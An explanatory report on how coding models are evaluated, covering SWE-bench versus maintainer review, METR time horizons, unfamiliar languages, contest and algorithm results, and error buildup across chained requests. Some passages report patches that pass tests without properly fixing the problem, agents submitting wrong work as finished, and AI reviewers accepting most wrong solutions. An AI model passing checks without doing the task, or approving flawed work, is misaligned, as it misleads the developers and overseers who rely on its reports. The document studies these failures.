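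Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Across all the problems, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

Some of the rejected patches worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, or passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. GPT-5 had considerably more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. Maintainers normally expect a pull request to include tests, but these maintainers had been told to ignore missing ones, so their review was lenient in this respect.

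The results probably overstate how much of the models' work could not be fixed. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the share of unacceptable patches may differ for models from late 2026. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen with newer models, but this trend became insignificant when METR looked only at models that had set a record.

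The maintainers also looked at 31 patches for 27 problems that had failed the tests. They found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit, which seems to conflict with this finding, examined only problems that o3 had trouble with. A test can also be unfair even when the patch it rejects is bad.

Newer tests are designed to include maintainers' judgment from the start. Cognition published one such test, FrontierCode, in June 2026 (AI Beat, 2026). More than 20 maintainers helped build it and wrote grading rules for their own projects. The rules cover the risk of regressions as well as correct behavior. OpenAI's evaluation team told the podcast Latent Space that it also wants tests with open-ended design decisions and more human review. Such tests are expensive, which is one reason automatic ones remain popular.

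### Measuring difficulty in human time

A score of 80% means little unless the reader knows how hard the problems are. METR's time horizon expresses difficulty as how long a skilled person needs to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

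$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly this chance falls each time task length doubles.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that its 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success, was 25 minutes. These two points give a β of about 0.56. The same curve predicts success on about 27% of eight-hour tasks. It predicts a 99% horizon of about half a minute, though METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it has too few suitable short tasks. For someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, the 80% horizon is a more useful guide than the better-known 50% horizon, though it still allows one failure in five.

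A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chances vary from task to task. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals were also new to the projects, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

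Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

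METR has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more. It had measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and locating that point on the curve requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, one more success or failure can move its horizon by many hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the collection nearly saturated.

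*How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that the original collection had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. Many of these were cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, which developers were training their models to do anyway. The post also questioned the logistic curve, but a METR employee replied that other curves give much the same exponential growth.

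Later checks mostly support the trend but cast doubt on the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10%, but that a consistent error could make any given horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

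In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. SWE-bench scores may not reflect this weakness, since the benchmark includes only work that a computer can check.

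### Choosing a model by its score

A high score on SWE-bench is good evidence that a model, in a suitable harness, can make small changes to well-known public projects when someone has described the problem. It is weaker evidence of how the model will do on a company's private code, and a manager can't tell from the score alone how much of the work will need correcting. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

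Liu and colleagues advise companies to test models on their own tasks, in the harness they will use. This avoids much of the contamination, but a small test can't reliably distinguish models of similar ability. With 100 tasks for each model, a company can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. If two models are closer than that, it may be better to choose the cheaper or faster one.

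## Do models fail on problems unlike those in their training data?

Models still fail on some unfamiliar problems, though much less often than in 2023, and their success depends heavily on what is unfamiliar. A familiar task can have changed rules, such as a version of Python that counts from one. A language or library can be so rare, new or private that the training data contains almost no code that uses it. A problem can also need an idea that nobody has published. The most impressive results of 2026 have come from problems of this last kind, which might seem the hardest.

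### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print` measures the length of something and `len` displays it. The code to display the length of x, normally `print(len(x))`, must now be written `len(print(x))`. Anyone who knows Python would find this odd but easy to follow.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) made 1,000 tests like this from functions on GitHub for *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. Each test began with a swap, followed by a function's first line and its docstring. It could end with either the original code, which the swap had made wrong, or a corrected version. Every model they scored this way, including GPT-3 and Codex, always gave the wrong ending the higher probability, and in the GPT-3 family the larger models preferred it more strongly. Chat models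 that saw both versions and had to choose did little better. GPT-4 was right less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's models 10–18%. Random guessing would score 50%, so familiarity with the original code was leading the models to the wrong answer.

This result is unsurprising given the pretraining objective. A huge number of files contain `print(len(` and hardly any contain a swap like this, so ignoring the swap barely raises a model's loss.

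Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed a rule that matters in many more programs. Python counts positions from zero, so `"cat"[1]` is "a". The researchers told models to use ThonPy, an imaginary language identical to Python except that it counts from one, so `"cat"[1]` is "c". The table shows GPT-4's results on tasks based on the HumanEval problems.

| Task for GPT-4 | Python | ThonPy |
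|---|---|---|
| Answer simple questions, such as what is at position 1 | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Predict what a program returns | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Write a function, all 164 problems | 87.4% | 68.2% |
| Write a function, 53 problems where the usual solution breaks | 82.5% | 40.5% |

GPT-4 answered about 90.9% of the simple questions correctly, which shows that it could apply the new rule. But a program may look up a position many times, and at that rate eleven lookups in a row would all be right only about 35% of the time. GPT-4 kept about 34% of its usual score at predicting what programs return, so occasional errors could explain most of the drop. In a similar test with arithmetic, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in base 9 correctly 38.6% of the time, and 88.4% of the time after seeing 16 worked examples.

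Models that reason before they answer do much better on problems unlike those in their training data. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave eleven models programs in a small language similar to C, together with formal rules for running them. One version swapped the meanings of operators, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". Another replaced the operators and keywords with symbols from an ancient Caucasian script. The models had to work out the final values of the variables without running any code. The short programs had a median length of 19 lines, and the long ones, which software generated at random, had a median of 794.

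| Model | Short, usual rules | Short, swapped | Short, new symbols | Long, usual rules | Long, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% | 51% | 14% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% | 16% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the swap almost perfectly in short programs, but its score fell by more than half in long ones. Weaker models did badly even on short programs. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason fell from 88% to 2%. It scored 58% with the new symbols, and most other models also scored higher with these than with the swap. The new symbols had no earlier meaning, so the main difficulty seems to be overriding a familiar rule rather than learning an unfamiliar one.

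A simpler test suggests that long calculations don't fully explain these failures. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) asked models only whether a program would finish or stop with an error, and which rule any error broke. Some tests changed the programming language's rules. If multiplication and division swap meanings, for example, `8 / 0` is harmless and `8 * 0` is an error. The open coding models tested did especially badly under changed rules, and worse as the programs got more complex.

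The leading models of late 2026 would probably beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on these tests, but I would not expect perfect scores on long programs, since GPT-5.6 Sol made many mistakes predicting long runs even under ordinary rules. It would be easier for a coding agent to write a short program that turns the swapped operators back into ordinary ones, and then run the result.

### Unfamiliar languages and libraries

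Programmers have invented some languages mainly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. This program adds two characters:

```
,>,<[->+<]>.
```

The commas read the characters into the first two cells. The loop in square brackets subtracts 1 from the first cell and adds 1 to the second until the first reaches zero, and the full stop prints the second. But computers store characters as code numbers, and the program adds those, so if the user types 2 and 3, it prints the letter e. Printing 5 instead takes more work, and handling numbers with several digits takes far more.

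*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on 80 short problems in Brainfuck and four other esoteric languages, including Whitespace, which consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. On GitHub, 684,596 projects are labelled "Python", 2,028 "Brainfuck" and 11 "Shakespeare". The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, although the prompt included the documentation and some versions of the test allowed five attempts with error messages in between. Every problem the models solved in these languages came from the easiest quarter.

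In the rarest languages, most of GPT-5.4's programs were not even valid. In Brainfuck, it usually wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, repeated the test in four of the languages with full coding agents. The agents could run programs as often as they liked and submit three answers per problem to hidden tests. This changed the results for GPT-5.4 completely:

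| Conditions for GPT-5.4 | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, with documentation | 2.5% |
| Up to five attempts, with error messages | 6.2% |
| Coding agent that must write Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Coding agent without that restriction | 98.8% |

Most of the improvement came from writing Python programs that generated Brainfuck, a method the prompt did not suggest. In Python, the agent could give a memory cell a name such as `total`, and it could write the code for printing a number once and reuse it in later problems. Claude Opus 4.6 used the same method. In one case, it wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, which failed the tests, and then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500 bytes of output passed.

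A generator only works if its author knows exactly what each command does, so these agents had to understand the unfamiliar language even though they avoided writing it directly. A good human programmer would probably do the same. Weaker agents could not manage it. Across the four languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. All six agents in the study scored within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, so a good score on familiar Python projects does little to predict how well an agent will cope with an unfamiliar language.

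Explaining the trick in words barely helped the weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without the explanation, but it solved 64 when the researchers gave it a small library of helper code. Haiku's score rose only from 4 to 7.

Brainfuck is hard by design, so these results don't separate rarity from difficulty. Gleam and MoonBit are a better test of rarity because they are ordinary languages that happen to be new. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) found that four models solved 0–1% of a set of hard problems in these two languages, compared with 59–89% in Python and Java. The low scores are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The training data of the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, ends in October 2023, before either language had a stable release, and this first test gave them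 no documentation. A person would also fail to write in a language they had never seen. Further pretraining on the little public code that exists raised the success rate of open models to about 15%, and combining this with an existing model's ability to follow instructions raised it above 25%.

Newer models have the same problem when they have no documentation. FORM is a language that physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that without documentation, no model, including the 756-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks. On a different set of more self-contained problems, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% without documentation, so that model had learned some of the language.

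Documentation helps most when an agent can also try things out. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tested this on Cangjie, a new programming language from Huawei. An agent that explored the documentation and checked its own code clearly outperformed both a model with extra training on the language and one that was automatically given relevant passages. Reading alone is often not enough for private libraries either. According to *To See is Not to Master* (2026), models frequently called a library's functions incorrectly even when the prompt contained the exact specifications they needed.

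Agents don't always check documentation. *Update from Hell* (2026) tested them on 203 tasks that required moving a project to a new version of a library. An agent using GPT-5.5 looked at the library's documentation or release notes in 97 tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness, but in only 18 in GitHub's Copilot harness. It inspected the library's own code much more often, in 172 and 151 tasks respectively, which is sensible because the code can't be out of date.

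For languages that are merely less common, the main penalty is now that models use more tokens. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, had agents with five different models solve 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. OCaml is much rarer than Python in public code. Four of the five models solved about as many problems in OCaml as in the other languages, while the small Gemma model did much worse. But OCaml took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens as Python on the same problems. The small Qwen model typically reached its first correct program after one step in Python and after six in OCaml, partly because its early OCaml programs often failed to compile. Some agents worked out the solution in Python first.

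### Contest problems that nobody has seen

Programming contests test whether a model can find the idea behind a solution. The organizers write new problems and keep them secret until the contest starts, so a model that enters live can't have seen the answers in training. However, the training data does include the standard techniques, and a new problem may resemble an old one. After the contest, people publish solutions, which makes the problem a much weaker test for models trained later.

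*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected problems as soon as they appeared in contests, before solutions were online. Former medalists from international contests classified the 584 problems collected by April 2025. No model solved any of the hard problems. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium ones and 83.1% of the easy ones.

The ratings help to make sense of the zero. Codeforces, the main source of the problems, gives contestants and problems ratings on the same scale. In the usual formula, a contestant with rating r solves a problem with rating d with probability

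$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(d-r)/400}}.$$

o4-mini-high had a rating of 2116, and the hard problems all had ratings above 3000. For a problem at 3000, the formula gives a probability of 0.6%. So a score of zero was roughly what one should expect from a strong contestant who was well below the level of these problems, and did not mean that such problems were out of reach for language models in general. The tracking site Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887 in 2026. At that rating, the probability is 34%.

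The medalists also found that models did well when a problem called for a known technique or a long but systematic derivation, and badly when it depended on one clever observation. In one such problem, Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice picks two neighboring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white; Bob does the same with blue. Whoever can't move loses. If there are more red cells than blue, Alice wins, and if there are more blue, Bob wins. If the numbers are equal, the winner depends only on the lengths of the stretches where the colors alternate. One can compute a value for each length by brute force, and the key observation is that these values repeat every 34 steps from length 100 on. A program that uses this fits in twenty lines.

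In the same month, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reported that o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached medal level on past problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). The two findings are compatible, because past problems may have been in the training data and a contestant can win a medal without solving the hardest problem.

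Three months later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the ICPC world finals, the top contest for university teams. No human team solved more than 11. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental reasoning model solved the last. *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders* (Crouse, 2025) summarizes an interview in which OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky explained that the experimental model also chose which of the many attempts to submit. El-Kishky mentioned a second attempt at the last problem, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports nine submissions.

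The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan were an even better test of clever observation, because problems in the Algorithm Division are known for needing a lot of thought and little code. In an exhibition match there in 2026, an OpenAI system without internet access solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. It solved three of the problems within two hours, but needed about three hours for the fourth and longer for the fifth. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

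Five problems are a small sample, OpenAI sponsored the event, and the system used extra computation that ordinary users may not get. But the weakness that the medalists found in 2025 no longer held back the strongest system a year later. Reinforcement learning on problems with automatic tests suits this kind of work particularly well.

A system that does well in programming contests would not necessarily be the best programmer in a company. A contest problem comes with a complete description, example answers and an exact test of success, and the solution is a short program that nobody will have to change. Real projects rarely have any of these features.

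### Algorithms that nobody had found

A model can't have memorized the answer to an open research problem, because no one knows the answer yet. A contest problem is new to the contestants, but its author already knows the answer.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms by editing programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop that imitates natural selection. The system keeps a collection of programs, and a language model changes some of the better ones. A separate program, the evaluator, runs and scores each new version, and high-scoring versions are more likely to be changed further. If the goal is to pack 26 circles into a square, for example, the evaluator can check that none overlap and use the sum of their radii as the score. The search can work even if most changes are useless, as long as the evaluator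 scores the few that help more highly.

One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries concerns multiplying matrices, grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics and AI. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For matrices of complex numbers, AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also lists more practical uses, including scheduling work in data centers, designing circuits and speeding up the code that multiplies matrices.

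People still have to decide what counts as better. They supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and usually the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered important constraints only after seeing early results.

In October 2026, AI helped to overturn two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for decades, about how fast two problems can be solved. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches for a matching pair by moving inward from both ends. Each search takes about n steps for a list of n numbers, so the whole method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a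 network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had found slightly faster methods, but assumed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, as Vassilevska Williams explains in a note, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

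This matters a great deal to theorists, who had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems, including measuring how different two tree-shaped structures are, have no algorithms much faster than the known ones. Those arguments no longer rule out faster algorithms. For a programmer, it changes almost nothing. With a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% larger than n to the power 1.9992, so if each step of the new method takes even slightly longer, the old method is faster.

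The next example is linear programming, which a bakery could use to find its most profitable mix of bread and cake, given limited flour and oven time. Existing efficient methods have a guaranteed limit on their arithmetic steps, but it depends on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. In a strongly polynomial method, the limit would depend only on how many quantities and constraints there are. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written solution that provides such a method. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, counts this among the two big open problems in her field; OpenAI released a solution to the other on the same day. Companies already solve enormous linear programs quickly with older methods, so the new one may not speed up anyone's software for a long time, if ever.

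These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only recombine solutions they have seen. We can't use them to estimate how often models fail at such problems, because companies publish their successes and rarely list the problems their models failed to solve. The results also don't show that a model can produce software ready for release, because a new algorithm is finished once someone has proved that it works, while software must also cope with damaged files, impatient users and changing requirements.

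### Unusual code without a referee

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known report of agents struggling with unusual code. In October 2025 he released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for training and running a small chatbot. He had written nearly all of it himself, with autocompletion, because the coding agents he tried were unhelpful on balance. He suspected the project was too unlike their training data.

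Karpathy gave an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When a model is trained on several chips, the chips have to combine their results at every step. Most people use a standard component called DDP for this. Karpathy had written his own, simpler routine, and the models kept trying to replace it with DDP.

As in the tests with swapped operators, the model followed the common pattern instead of what the code in front of it actually did. The important difference, I think, is that when a model treats a swapped `+` as addition, it gets a wrong answer, which a test can catch. A version of nanochat that used DDP would probably have trained a good chatbot. Its only fault was that Karpathy didn't want it to use DDP, and no test checked for that.

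His own practice changed quickly. In January 2026, he wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write about 80% of it in December. In March he released autoresearch, in which an agent edits a simplified version of nanochat's training code, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. This is one programmer's experience and doesn't prove that agents now follow unusual designs, but it suggests that they can handle unusual code when they can measure whether a change was an improvement.

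Novelty is now most likely to cause failures where no such check exists. A model will probably make mistakes if it must follow a long program under changed rules without running it, or use a company's private language without documentation or a way to try its code. Agents that have documentation and can run code do far better, though the weaker ones may still fail. Failures are hardest to catch in projects that deliberately depart from common practice, because the conventional version can pass every test. Someone who runs such a project should write down the departures and check the agent's changes against them.

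## Why do models fail on long or loosely specified work?

In 2021 Codex's developers tested the model on requests that combined several steps. They wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character, and chained them into longer and longer requests. Each additional operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, a request with six operations would succeed 32 to 243 times less often than a request with one. The developers noted that, unlike Codex, a programmer who can chain two such operations can chain ten.

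Today's agents could presumably handle these requests easily, but a similar decline shows up in much longer work. The best agents often can't make twenty ordinary changes to a project without leaving something broken, mainly because they don't detect their own mistakes. Loosely worded requests cause a different failure, in which the code works but isn't what the project needed.

### Do errors multiply with length?

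The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made the best-known argument that long outputs are a problem for language models by design. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

$$P=(1-e)^n.$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. For a program of 10,000 tokens to be right half of the time, that chance would have to be about 0.007%. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) concluded that models of this kind are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. Another slide lists help with writing code among their strengths. The two slides are compatible if "help" means suggesting a few lines at a time.

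The algebra is correct, but according to Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, it rests on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing can undo an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

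For programs, the assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a process that can recover. If a system goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a system that has gone wrong recovers with probability r, then the chance that it is on track after n steps is

$$P_n=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n.$$

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula, and an e of 5% leaves a 36% chance of success after 20 steps. With an r of 20%, the chance is 80%, and it stays at about 80% however many steps follow. If a system can notice and repair its errors, its chance of success therefore doesn't keep falling as the steps add up, even if it makes just as many errors.

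*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) challenges the assumption of a constant error rate. It argues that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, like the two decisive tokens in the earlier 60-token function. That alone would only slow the decline, because if a program twice as long has twice as many key tokens, its chance of being correct still falls exponentially with length. The paper predicts a much gentler decline because it assumes that key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer. This assumption seems more plausible for an essay than for software, where every new function brings new decisions.

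Errors can also make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by inserting mistakes into the record of a model's own earlier answers. The more mistakes were inserted, the less accurate the later answers became, and larger models were affected too. Miranda proposes measuring which formula fits real systems but reports no results.

### Twenty requests in a row

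Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this on coding agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made, along with tests for it. A language model wrote each request's description from those tests, and three different models had to agree that the description was fair.

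The agent gets the first request and the project's code, works until it considers the request finished, and submits the result. Hidden tests grade the submission, but nobody tells the agent how it did. The second request arrives in a new conversation, with the code as the agent left it, and so on up to the twentieth. The agent doesn't know that the requests form a chain. If a submission fails the hidden tests for its own request, Cuadron and Gupta call it a silent miss.

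A chain counts as complete if the final code passes the hidden tests for all 20 requests, so an agent can make a mistake and still succeed by repairing it later. A stricter measure also requires the code for each request to pass when the agent submits it, and no passing test to fail later. The ten agents completed an average of 51% of the chains, and just under 40% by the stricter measure. The table shows six of the agents.

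| Model | Single requests on the developers' code | Requests within chains | Chains completed | Chains with no failure at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.1% | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93.4% | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6% | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

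These models perform about the same on single requests, but on chains of requests the best completes 27.5 percentage points more than the worst. A test that grades one change at a time would miss most of this difference.

Multiplication explains the last column well. Cuadron and Gupta report failure rates of 3% to 6% per request, apparently counting only chains in which nothing had gone wrong yet. Over twenty requests, this gives

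$$0.97^{20}\approx 0.54\quad\text{and}\quad 0.94^{20}\approx 0.29,$$

which is close to the 55.8% of the best agent and the 27.5% of the worst. LeCun's formula therefore describes unsupervised agents fairly well if n is the number of requests.

It describes them badly if n is the number of tokens. Even if a request took only 1,000 tokens, a 97% success rate would allow only one uncorrected error in about 33,000 tokens. Agents surely write wrong tokens more often than that. But while working on a request, an agent can run the code, read the error message and try again. The agent using Claude Opus 5.5 typically called the model about eleven times per request. Once an agent has submitted its code, it gets no signal that anything is wrong, and most mistakes stay in the code. Across the ten agents, only 14–33% of the tests that failed ever passed again.

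The errors aren't fully independent, though. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 16% of the chains, and all ten failed another 16%. If failures had been independent, one would expect fewer than one such chain. Some requests are hard for every model, so a chain that contains one is likely to fail whichever agent works on it.

### Bad code or unchecked code?

Late in a chain of requests, an agent is building on its own code, which is nearly as good a foundation as human code if it has passed the tests. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project. In one, the developers had written the code for all the earlier requests. In the other, the agent had written it, retrying until each request passed its hidden tests. The agents did about 1 percentage point worse on their own code on average, and 3.6 points worse at most. This result covers only chains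 of the length tested, and agent code may still become harder to maintain over many changes.

When the next request came straight after a silent miss, however, the failure rate rose by an average of 18 points, to almost three times its previous level. Part of the rise is because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. To allow for that, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' code at the same point in the project's history, and the agents failed 9 to 19 points less often. Since who wrote the code makes so little difference, most of that gap must come from the undetected mistake.

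Unrepaired mistakes also accumulate. GPT-6 Astra completed 93.9% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 89.4% when one was, 78.3% when two were and 69.1% when three or more were.

For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request. Agents also left out parts of the description or got the logic wrong. A language model assigned these causes and no person checked them, so they are a rough guide. BOBA-Bench is also limited because it covers only Python, many of the projects are small, and the requests in a chain don't all depend on one another.

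### Checking their own work

Agents write and run tests before they submit, but in BOBA-Bench these tests barely lowered the chance of a silent miss. An agent that misunderstands a request is likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding. For example, if it reads "within 30 days" as "fewer than 30 days", its test may confirm that the program rejects day 30.

Having a second agent review the work did not reliably catch silent misses. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them silent misses and half correct solutions to the same requests by the same models. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models were too lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong solutions. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

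This is a hard test for a reviewer, because the model that wrote each wrong solution had already failed to catch the mistake. Reviewers would probably do better on first drafts, which still contain the obvious mistakes. But when an agent works unsupervised, a reviewer needs to catch the kind of wrong solution used in this test.

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents avoid mistakes that aren't mentioned in the request. They collected 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change did its job but introduced a defect, and the second fixed it, typically about three months later. They gave agents only the task behind the first change, then checked whether the agents completed it and whether they avoided the defect.

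One task was to reorder the steps by which a library builds a class from its fields. The new order caused the library to read a list of fields twice. That is harmless for an ordinary list, but users often supplied a Python generator, which produces its values only once:

```python
fields = (name for name in ["id", "email"])
list(fields)   # ['id', 'email']
list(fields)   # []
```

The second reading finds nothing. Storing the values after the first reading fixes the problem in one line, but all eleven models missed it.

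On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without the defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 24.5% without it. The models could usually fix such a defect once they knew about it. Five of them were given descriptions of the defects and fixed 91.2% of them.

The experiment shows that agents seldom do better than the original developers did, even when the repair is well within the agents' ability. The human developers introduced every one of these defects and their reviewers let them through, so the developers would score zero by the same measure. The low score therefore doesn't show that agents are worse at this than people.

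Asking Claude Opus 5 to review its own work raised the share of tasks it completed without the defect from 24.5% to 35.9%. But the share it completed at all, with or without the defect, fell from 77.8% to 68.4%, because some of its extra changes broke what it had been asked to do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a simple instruction at the start to think about unstated edge cases worked better than a review at the end. It raised the share of tasks completed without the defect from 18.4% to 31.6% and lowered overall completion by only about 2 points. The same instruction made the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worse on both measures.

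### What one outside message changes

Agents on BOBA-Bench do better with even a minimal outside check. In another version of the experiment, an agent that failed a request got a message saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The message mainly raises r in the recovery formula. Without it, agents repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests by the next request, depending on the model; with it, they repaired 28–60%. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the code had been right all along.

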